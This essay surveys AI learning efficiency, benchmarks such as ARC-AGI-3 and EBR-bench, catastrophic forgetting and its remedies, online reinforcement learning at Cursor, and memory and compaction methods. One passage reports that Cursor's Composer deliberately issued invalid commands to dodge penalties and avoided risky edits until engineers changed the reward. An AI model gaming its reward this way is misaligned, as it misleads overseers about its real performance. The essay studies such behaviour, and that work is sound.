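It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. ARC Prize withheld the private games, but it had released three sample games in a preview in July 2025, so companies had plenty of time to train on similar ones. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the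 genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

This is a serious objection to treating ARC-AGI-3 as proof that models can handle any new task, but it is weaker as an explanation of the whole rise in scores. A model that has practised many puzzle games still has to discover the rules of the one it is tested on, and people who had played video games also brought useful experience to the test. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, which Faisal says will require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

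### Games that models can't have studied

Commercial games are another source of unfamiliar tasks, because a model can't have read about a game that came out after its training data ends. OpenAI points to a recording by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, in which GPT-5.6 Sol wins a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. One recorded win is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. The game is also a sequel, and there is plenty of advice online about the original, so much of what the model had read may still have applied.

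In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI tests agents on a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, chosen because there is little useful advice about it online. The agents get the rulebook but have to discover the 21 scored objectives and a good strategy for themselves. They play the opening part ten times, taking notes, and their score is the better of their last two attempts. An experienced person needs two to four hours for a single attempt.

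The first models that Epoch AI tested hardly improved with practice and stayed far below an expert. GPT-6 Astra then scored much higher, partly because it worked out how to use one card to avoid most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without getting its full benefit, while the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card to measure broader learning. Even without it, the leading models now do better on average than the median person and occasionally match the best player. Only 13 people completed the study, all from the designers' networks, so the human baseline is rough.

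Models now improve with practice too. In one setup, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when it had ten playthroughs than when it had two. Other leading models gained two or three.

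## Do they need far more experience than people do?

GPT-6 Astra learned most of ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than a typical person, but before it played any of them, it had probably trained on more text than a person would take in during 100,000 childhoods. These comparisons concern the sample efficiency (how much a learner gets from a given amount of experience) of two different kinds of learning. Experience changes a model's weights during training, while in a session the weights stay fixed and the model learns from its context window.

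### How slow training can produce a fast learner

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time, because a large change to fit one example would harm its performance on others. Learning a skill therefore takes many examples.

But one of the skills a model builds up this way is learning from context. Suppose a document defines an invented unit, the blick, as three metres, and a page later gives the length of a five-blick rope in metres. The model can't have memorised the answer, so to predict "15" it has to find the definition and apply it. Ordinary text contains many similar cases, such as a late chapter that mentions a character from chapter one, or code that calls a function defined at the top of the file. Each case strengthens the connections that carry information from earlier text into the next prediction. After training on trillions of tokens, a model may need only one example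 of a new notation to use it correctly.

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) examines a similar effect in small networks. An outer loop of training slowly adjusts a network's weights over many related tasks. In the inner loop, the trained network adapts to a new task using only its short-term memory. The outer loop needs a lot of experience, and the inner loop then needs very little. However, the paper describes such networks as efficient only within a domain, while ordinary training is inefficient but works for almost anything. If language models have the same limit, they will learn quickly in a session when the new material resembles something from training and poorly when it doesn't. This is hard to check because they have trained on so much.

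Reinforcement learning is slower still. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. If a model passes with probability p, the average is

information per attempt = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is only 0.08 bits when the model passes one time in a hundred. For the longest chains of reasoning, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the gain below one bit per 10,000 tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides a correction.

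### Where "a millionth" comes from

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. He gives the calculation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years make about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens, so "a millionth" is near the end of his range that is least favourable to models.

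The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as experience:

| What counts for the person | Person's total | Model with 20 trillion tokens | Model with 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 200 million tokens | 100,000 times as much | 500,000 times |
| Words plus the whole genome, counted as text | 450 million tokens | 44,000 times | 220,000 times |
| All the senses, at 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 200 times | 1,000 times |
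| The words of 1,000 people, to match the model's wider knowledge | 200 billion tokens | 100 times | 500 times |
| Sight in raw bytes | 760 terabytes | 0.08 times | 0.4 times |

The last row extends an estimate by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, he multiplies a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours by two megabytes of visual signals a second. By this count, the child has received about 115 terabytes of data, more than the 60 terabytes for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each.

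Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Spread over 18 years, 100 billion tokens is about 265 a second, while LeCun counts two million bytes a second. The lower figure is probably closer to what a person can learn from, since one moment usually looks much like the last. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun concludes from his figure that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, and his new company is building systems that learn from the physical world instead.

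People born blind miss most of this sensory data, yet they are just as intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deaf or blind people may do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. These cases are a strong objection to explaining the gap by the volume of sensory data. They don't show that people could do without physical experience, because a blind child still touches, moves and hears.

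Gwern also suggests that children learn efficiently because they can choose what to learn about. Someone trying to find a number between one and a million needs only 20 yes-or-no questions if each one halves the range. If the questions were instead "is it above this?" for numbers picked at random, they would need over a million on average to be certain. Pretraining is more like asking random questions, because the model doesn't choose what to read next.

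### Evolution and the size of the brain

Another explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. A million generations of ancestors, each with as much experience as a modern child, would add 200 trillion tokens and close the gap, but the genome passes on hardly any of that experience. It has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the largest models take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network's weights. It could have found a good learning method and good built-in rewards, which take much less space to describe. That would help explain why people learn efficiently, but people would still learn more from each example than models do.

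Size might matter too. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with a guess of five trillion weights for a leading model, and larger networks learn more from each example. To see how far this could go, he uses a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

prediction error = minimum + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. When engineers split a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Nobody has tested the formula near this extreme, but a factor of 8.5 is far too small to explain a 100,000-fold gap.

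The model's wider knowledge explains more of the difference. No person knows medicine, tax law and dozens of programming languages in as much detail as a leading model. The table's figure of 1,000 people is only an illustration, and it favours the model because much of what those people heard and read would overlap. Even so, the model needs 100 to 500 times as much as all of them combined.

Patel's best evidence comes from skills that models learn after pretraining, when they already have this broad knowledge. AI companies hire specialists for tasks as narrow as turning old files into polished Word documents, and he estimates that teaching each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn one more programming language. This comparison avoids most of the problems with counting words, but it may overstate how much experience models need.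 A company that wants near-perfect reliability will buy more examples than a model needs for ordinary competence, and a model can often use an unfamiliar language after reading its manual in the same session.

### Learning to drive in 20 hours

LeCun said that AI still can't do level-5 driving, which most 17-year-olds can learn with 20 hours of practice (NDTV, 2026). Level 5 means driving without human help in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). LeCun was replying to Elon Musk, who declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, two days after the announcement that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun (2024) had already used the example of the teenage driver in a lecture at Harvard.

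One reply was that the teenager had also had 17 years of training. Counting those years greatly reduces the gap but doesn't close it. LeCun said that companies have billions of hours of driving data. One billion hours is 50 million times as long as 20 hours, and still about 10,000 times as long as the roughly 99,000 waking hours in 17 years. Patel likewise puts the remaining difference at three to four orders of magnitude.

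A fairer test would give a general learning system 17 years of varied experience and then 20 hours of driving practice. No company has shown a system that passes it. Car makers have a practical handicap, because the network has to fit on a computer in the car, and smaller networks need more data. These networks also aren't reasoning models, so driving is only indirect evidence about what a reasoning model could learn.

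Others replied that driverless cars already carry passengers and drive better than people. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed about 1.53 million driverless rides that month in California alone.

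Waymo produced the safety analysis itself, but independent research mostly supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in only one of the four cities, Austin.

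None of this amounts to level 5. Waymo's safety record comes entirely from urban roads the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis have passed 10 million miles, but the company didn't say how many were unsupervised (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla's Austin service covers 690 square miles and doesn't yet use highways (Teslarati, *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs*, 2026).

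A new driver can try an unfamiliar town the day after passing the test, but no 17-year-old drives safely in all conditions either, so level 5 is a higher standard than LeCun's teenager meets. Where Waymo operates, its cars are already safer than the average driver. Their safety record shows that enough data can make up for inefficient learning, but it doesn't rebut LeCun's point about how much practice the cars needed.

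### Robots and household work

LeCun's case is stronger in robotics. In his 2024 lecture, he pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn in minutes to clear the table and fill a dishwasher. In his 2026 post, he said robots still couldn't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a humanoid robot or a robot arm by remote control within hours. If someone can use the arm to fold laundry, the arm is good enough, and the robot's inability to do it alone comes from its software. In 2026 he wrote that millions of hours of demonstrations still hadn't taught robots to do complex, open-ended work. He had earlier said that teaching a robot to pick up dishes meant collecting data in a thousand different homes.

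The remote operator also brings a lifetime of handling objects, so the person needed more experience than the few hours of practice. Robots have no equivalent of the internet, which has trillions of examples that people produced for other reasons. Poor results in robotics may therefore come from a shortage of data as much as from poor learning, though a learner as efficient as a child wouldn't need so much data.

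### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, thinks this is part of a broader weakness. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever compared two students who both excel at competitive programming, one after practising for 10,000 hours and memorising every technique, the other after only 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He added that companies may choose training tasks with public tests in mind. Together with weak generalisation, this could explain why a model with excellent test scores can introduce a second bug while fixing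 the first, then bring back the first when told about the second.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may have helped people a great deal with vision and movement. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he spent most of his time at home. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do.

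This is a good argument against the idea that people inherit a separate talent for each task, but it isn't conclusive. Mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning, and most people need years of schooling to learn it. Sutskever also gave no measurements. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis a year later shows how well a model can do in mathematics, but not that it needed less practice than a person.

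Part of Sutskever's explanation is the value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can feel that a turn was clumsy. The basic form of reinforcement learning gives a model no such signal until it finishes the task. Sutskever suspects that emotions provide some of these signals in people. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

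Yet he thinks a value function would only speed up what training can already do, so it can't be his whole explanation. He believes that some principle of learning is missing and that engineers can probably build it in, but he declined to describe it. He conceded that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make it harder for models to match people.

### When one expensive education is enough

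Training happens once, and every user benefits. If a company spends $100 million to teach a model a skill and customers use that skill in a billion sessions, the training costs ten cents a session. A person who had to study every public program on GitHub before writing one would never earn back the cost, but revenue from a model can cover it because many copies work at once. For common office tasks, this convincingly answers the complaint about inefficiency, and Patel accepts that the AI companies' revenue supports it.

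The answer depends on having many customers who need the same skill. If only one laboratory needed the $100 million skill and used it in 1,000 sessions, each session would cost $100,000. The answer also depends on having enough examples, which is a problem for skills that a model can't practise on replays, such as running an election campaign. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections. Patel argues that even software engineers regularly face problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

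Optimists hope that practice on enough different tasks will produce a model that learns quickly in every domain, even when the skill is rare. Such a model wouldn't need a thousand elections in training if it could learn from one campaign as quickly as a person does. The new games are evidence for this, but a game gives clear feedback within a few moves, while a campaign may not give any for months.

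Patel suggests that practice on office work may not carry over to starting a business. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones, which could mean that skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and a company can also train on longer contexts. But even a model that learned to run a campaign within a long context would lose what it had learned when the session ended, unless something saved it.

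## Why do models stop learning after release, and can their weights keep changing?

AI companies freeze a model's weights at release. The weights hold everything the model learned in training, so they would be the obvious place to save what it learns in a session. The best-known reason for freezing them is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first described in small networks in 1989 and which still affects large language models.

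### How new training overwrites old

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose earlier training has set both weights to 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. An engineer now wants the input (1, 0) to give 3. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. The second input is 0, so only w₁ changes, rising from 1 to 3. The input (1, 0) now gives 3, but (1, 1) gives 4 instead of 2.

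The model could have learned both examples, because weights of (3, −1) give 3 for the new input and still give 2 for the old one. If training alternates between the two examples, one update on the new example might move the weights to (2, 1). The old example then gives 3, which is too high, so the next update lowers both weights, to (1.5, 0.5). Repeating these two updates brings the weights ever closer to (3, −1).

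Researchers describe a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (learning new ones). Freezing a model's weights makes it perfectly stable but unable to learn, while training it only on new examples lets it learn but makes it forget old abilities. It is unclear whether larger models forget less. *Transformer* mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, while *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites studies in which larger models and more pretraining data reduced forgetting.

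A network can also lose its plasticity, which is its ability to learn. After long training on one task after another, it may learn new tasks poorly, even when forgetting the old ones is acceptable. If a unit stops responding to any input, the error signal no longer reaches its weights, and further training can't bring it back into use. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few little-used units with fresh random ones. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has since co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. But the two-weight model forgot even though it had room for both lessons, so restoring plasticity doesn't by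 itself prevent forgetting.

### Practising old material with new

The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training. Replay has been so common that researchers have mostly treated memory as a store of old data to replay, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on memory for learning agents.

With replay, a company has to keep the old data and decide which parts to include, though it doesn't have to repeat all of pretraining. A small sample from 20 trillion tokens will miss many abilities that someone relies on. Every update also takes more computation, because some of it goes to things the model could already do.

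Engineers can use the old model's behaviour, instead of its training data, to help recover earlier abilities. After the new training, they have the model respond to general prompts and train it to respond more like its original version. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had been trained to answer chemistry questions. The chemistry training had cut its average score on six tests of earlier abilities from 65.5% to 53.4%, and the extra training raised it to 60.2%.

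### Protecting the weights that matter

Another approach discourages changes to weights that were important for old tasks. DeepMind introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. Training minimises

total = error on new task + λ × sum over weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

A weight's importance measures how much a small change in it would affect the old outputs, and λ sets how strong the protection is.

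In the two-weight model, both weights have an importance of 1 for the old example. With λ = 1 and a squared error, the total is (w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², which is smallest at (2, 1). The new example then gives 2 instead of 3, and the old one gives 3 instead of 2. Changing λ favours one example or the other, but no value leads to (3, −1), which fits both. The old example depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising one does no harm if the other falls by the same amount, but the penalty treats each weight separately and penalises both changes.

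Penalties also do badly on Split-MNIST, a standard small test in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compares eight methods on it and finds that elastic weight consolidation doesn't prevent forgetting. The paper argues that forgetting depends on whether a network has a signal that selects different weights for different tasks, not on how many weights it has.

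Engineers can also leave the old weights unchanged and add new ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, adjusts the output of a block of frozen weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 block has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter made of two 4,096 by 8 strips has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

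Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. The note can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Repeated training can also overwrite what an adapter learned earlier, as it does in the main network.

### Why a model's own answers do less damage

In the experiments on transfer, reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, usually damaged other abilities less than imitation did. *RL's Razor* compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, which learned mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion, which learned to pick up a can. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, but imitation reached similar scores on the new tasks only by damaging those earlier abilities. The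 damage was greatest when the model learned mathematics.

The researchers then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting. The best was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from where they started. One version is

KL = sum over answers of new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, right answer B 30% of the time and right answer C 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning could remove the wrong answer and keep B and C in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The divergence from the original model is then 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead learns to imitate an expert who always writes C, it is also always right, but it changes much more, with a divergence of 2.30.

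To test this with little computation, the researchers trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so the network could be right in many ways. The divergence explained 93% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, and 96% with the old and new probabilities swapped in the formula. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, which may be another reason that penalties on weight changes work poorly.

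Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct answers were closest to the network's original ones and trained it to imitate those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come from staying close to the original answers, not from reinforcement learning itself. In the language models, divergence from the original answers explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers didn't test the largest models, and they don't know why a bigger shift on the new task does more damage to old ones.

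Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered some scores on other kinds of task. They theorize that it preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than imitation does, because it strengthens every strategy that earns a reward, while imitation strengthens only the strategies in the examples.

### Learning from examples by self-distillation

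Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many jobs provide only examples of good work. Self-distillation uses these examples by giving one model two roles. The student is given a question and writes an answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, is given both the question and an expert's answer. At each word of the student's answer, training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore trains on its own answers, with a teacher whose writing is similar to its own.

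The Qwen model chose the right software tool in 42% of cases without an example and in all of them with one, so learning from the teacher could improve its score without an example. The table gives each method's score on the new task, then its average on the six tests of earlier abilities.

| Training (% on new task / earlier abilities) | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
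| Imitation | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Imitation, then practice with the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more than those trained by imitation and forgot very little. When one model learned all three skills in sequence through self-distillation, it kept the earlier ones. With imitation, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next.

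The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. After plain training on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, the model got only 9% of questions fully right. Imitating written answers raised this to 80%, and self-distillation to 89%, close to the 91% the model scored when given the right article. The model could also use the facts to answer indirect questions that the training questions hadn't covered, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. It scored 98% on these with self-distillation and 80% with imitation.

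Exact details may be harder to store in a model's weights. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a Georgia Tech method in which a second model writes news articles and questions about invented events from 2030 to 2035. A Llama 3.1 model trained on this material answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. But the updated models sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better.

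Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation, and its success depends on how well the model learns from context. On the chemistry task, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with imitation, but one with 7 billion did four points better and one with 14 billion did seven points better. The trend favours large models, though three skills are far fewer than a worker learns in a year. Self-distillation also needs expert answers from people or stronger models. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant that gives the teacher error messages instead, which an agent could collect itself.

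### Layers that learn at different speeds

In the brain, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the neocortex changes slowly, so a new memory doesn't immediately disturb old knowledge. Language models have a context that changes with every token and disappears after the session, and stored knowledge that doesn't change at all, with nothing in between. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

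Their design at Google, called Hope, has a chain of blocks that update their own weights at different intervals. A block with an interval of C tokens follows the rule

every C tokens: new weights = old weights − sum over the last C tokens of (learning rate × error signal)

Over a document of 8,192 tokens, a block that updates every 512 tokens does so 16 times, while one that updates every 8,192 tokens does so once. The fast block adapts to the document while the slow one changes little. If an update erases something from one block, another may still hold it and can help restore it.

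Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort bank customers' questions, other requests and encyclopedia entries into 70 to 150 categories introduced in stages. They were more accurate than both models using elastic weight consolidation and Llama models that relied only on their context.

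The full Hope design, which also replaces standard attention, was much weaker at some kinds of recall. When the models had to retrieve the right item from several similar ones in a 16,000-token text, Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time and a standard transformer 61.4%. A version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8%, so the new blocks made little difference on this task.

Bing Liu told Transformer that Hope was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Google hadn't tested whether it could learn new skills in real settings, and people still had to supply neatly prepared data. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said the work might be enough for continual learning but that he doubted it.

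A follow-up from his group, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), argues that Hope only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge has to fit into the same number of weights. The researchers propose a "sleep" phase in which the model activates fresh weights, transfers what it has recently learned into them and then practises on material it has written itself. They report that this combination of added capacity and replay helped in tests of continual learning and of adding facts. However, the model grows as it learns, so a system that kept learning for years would become steadily more expensive to run.

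### Products whose weights change with use

Most companies retrain their models periodically. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wrote that other providers typically released a new model every few months, after training on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers. Users accepted suggestions from a retrained code-completion model 12% more often and kept 20% more of the suggested characters, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. The coding company Cognition says it uses feedback from users to guide each new training run. For example, when its engineers noticed that their agent had no efficient way to look up definitions in a program, they built tools for this and retrained the model to use them.

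The code editor Cursor works much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor records which suggestions people accept, adjusts the weights and releases the new version, all within 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

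0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Users gained mainly by seeing fewer bad ones.

In March 2026, Cursor reported using the same approach for Composer, a full coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that turns billions of tokens of use into rewards, updates all the weights, checks for regressions and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response delay fell by 10.3%.

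These products show that a company can update a model several times a day without ruining it, but not yet that a model can learn a job as an employee does. Cursor pools feedback from all its users, so one programmer's correction has almost no effect on what that programmer sees the next day. The company is only exploring versions for particular organisations. Composer also works in a field where feedback usually arrives within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks.

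Engineers also had to fix the feedback. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose to avoid a penalty when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

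### Reasons to freeze the weights anyway

Preventing forgetting entirely would make some other problems worse. If a model learned from one law firm's documents and then served rival firms, it might repeat something confidential. A company can delete a client's file from a database, but it can't easily find and undo the changes that the file made to billions of weights. Giving each client a separate copy of the model would keep their information apart, but each copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up at least a terabyte at one byte per weight. Adapters are much smaller, but they can hold less information.

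Users can also teach a model the wrong things. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily train a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones might eventually make it forget its original training. Pooling feedback from many people limits each person's influence but also removes much of the benefit of personal learning.

Even honest feedback would make models behave differently for different people. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that companies rely on static weights to build trust, because a system that worked yesterday should work today. A bank that has checked how a model handles loan applications would have to check again after every update, and if each branch had its own version, the bank would have to check every version.

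Safety tests have the same weakness. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that results from before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Cursor tests every new version, which is sensible for a coding tool, but a fixed set of tests can miss a new kind of misbehaviour. The problem is greater for a model that learns differently with each customer, because no central team would see every version before customers used it.

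### Did continual learning get solved in 2026?

Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from solving it.

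Douglas didn't say what would count as a satisfying solution. If it means a general-purpose model that keeps learning new skills from its work, stores them in its weights and retains the old ones, the evidence up to early December 2026 doesn't show that his prediction has come true. Cursor's models meet part of this description for programming, with engineers supervising the feedback. Self-distillation works well for adding a few skills to small models. In June 2026, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues still described language models as largely static after release.

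Newer experiments let models change weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a team led from the University of Illinois gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights and some graded mathematics problems, but no training tools. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. At MIT, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Because the edit was so small and the gain so large, it probably helped the small model make better use of what it had already learned.

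The Illinois model started every session from its original weights, so its gains didn't build on each other. An experiment on continual learning would have to keep each edit, add the next and check that the model didn't get worse at anything else. The researchers want a person to approve every new version a model makes of itself.

Amodei's weaker statement has held up better. The methods from 2025 and 2026 greatly reduce forgetting in small models without any new theory of learning, and self-distillation works better as models grow. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that changing the weights is necessary. He expects that companies can get something indistinguishable from human learning by continuing to scale their present systems. A model that kept good enough notes might then satisfy Douglas even if its weights stayed frozen.

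## Can notes, memory and long contexts do the work of continual learning?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says AI companies are betting that nobody will need to change a model's weights if it learns well enough within a session and the session can last long enough. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become useful. A model that could hold six months of work in its context window might learn the job there.

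A person hears and reads about two million words in six months of office work, at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, which is somewhat more than Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-million-token window could hold. An agent fills a window much faster because it also takes in code, tables, screenshots and its own reasoning.

### How a model with fixed weights can carry experience forward

The simplest method is to keep everything in the context window. The harness appends each task's instructions, actions, results and feedback, so a model starting its tenth task still has the first nine in its context. To avoid reprocessing all this text for every new word, the model stores numbers for each token in a KV cache. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer needs about 330 kilobytes per token, or about 655 gigabytes for a single user's two million tokens. Models also tend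 to use long inputs less well than short ones. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how this "context rot" leads agents to shorten their context even before the window is full.

A model can instead write notes, which the harness saves and puts into the context window next time. With a notepad, the model keeps revising one document and rereads all of it. A system called Mem0 automatically extracts short facts and retrieves the ones that best match the current step. Another system, ACE, updates a playbook of lessons after each task.

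Compaction, one of the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, replaces old text with a summary whenever the record of a job in progress nears the context window's limit. A long job may need many rounds of compaction, so later summaries are made from earlier ones.

*KVMem* (2026) explains that compaction can't be completely safe because two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose a customer's spending limit was $500 in one history and $5,000 in another, and both summaries mention only that the customer has a limit. If someone later asks for the figure, a model working from the summary can't be right in both cases. A longer summary makes such losses rarer, but no summary can rule them out unless its writer knows which details will matter.

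*CompAct-Bench* (2026) lists six kinds of error in agents' failures after compaction, including missing facts, distorted goals and lost progress. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five methods with four leading models on three benchmarks of long tasks. No method consistently beat the model's own default summary, even when the harness also saved the full earlier text to a file. This may be because a model has to realise it is missing something before it opens the file, or because these benchmarks rarely require old details.

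### Patel's objections and the best replies

Patel objects that a KV cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more and more users. But old experience can be kept outside the cache as plain text, where two million words take up only about 12 megabytes, and a model can load just the part it needs. For material that many requests share, Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes how to train a much smaller cache in advance to replace the full one. Finding the right piece of old experience when it's needed is a harder problem than storing it.

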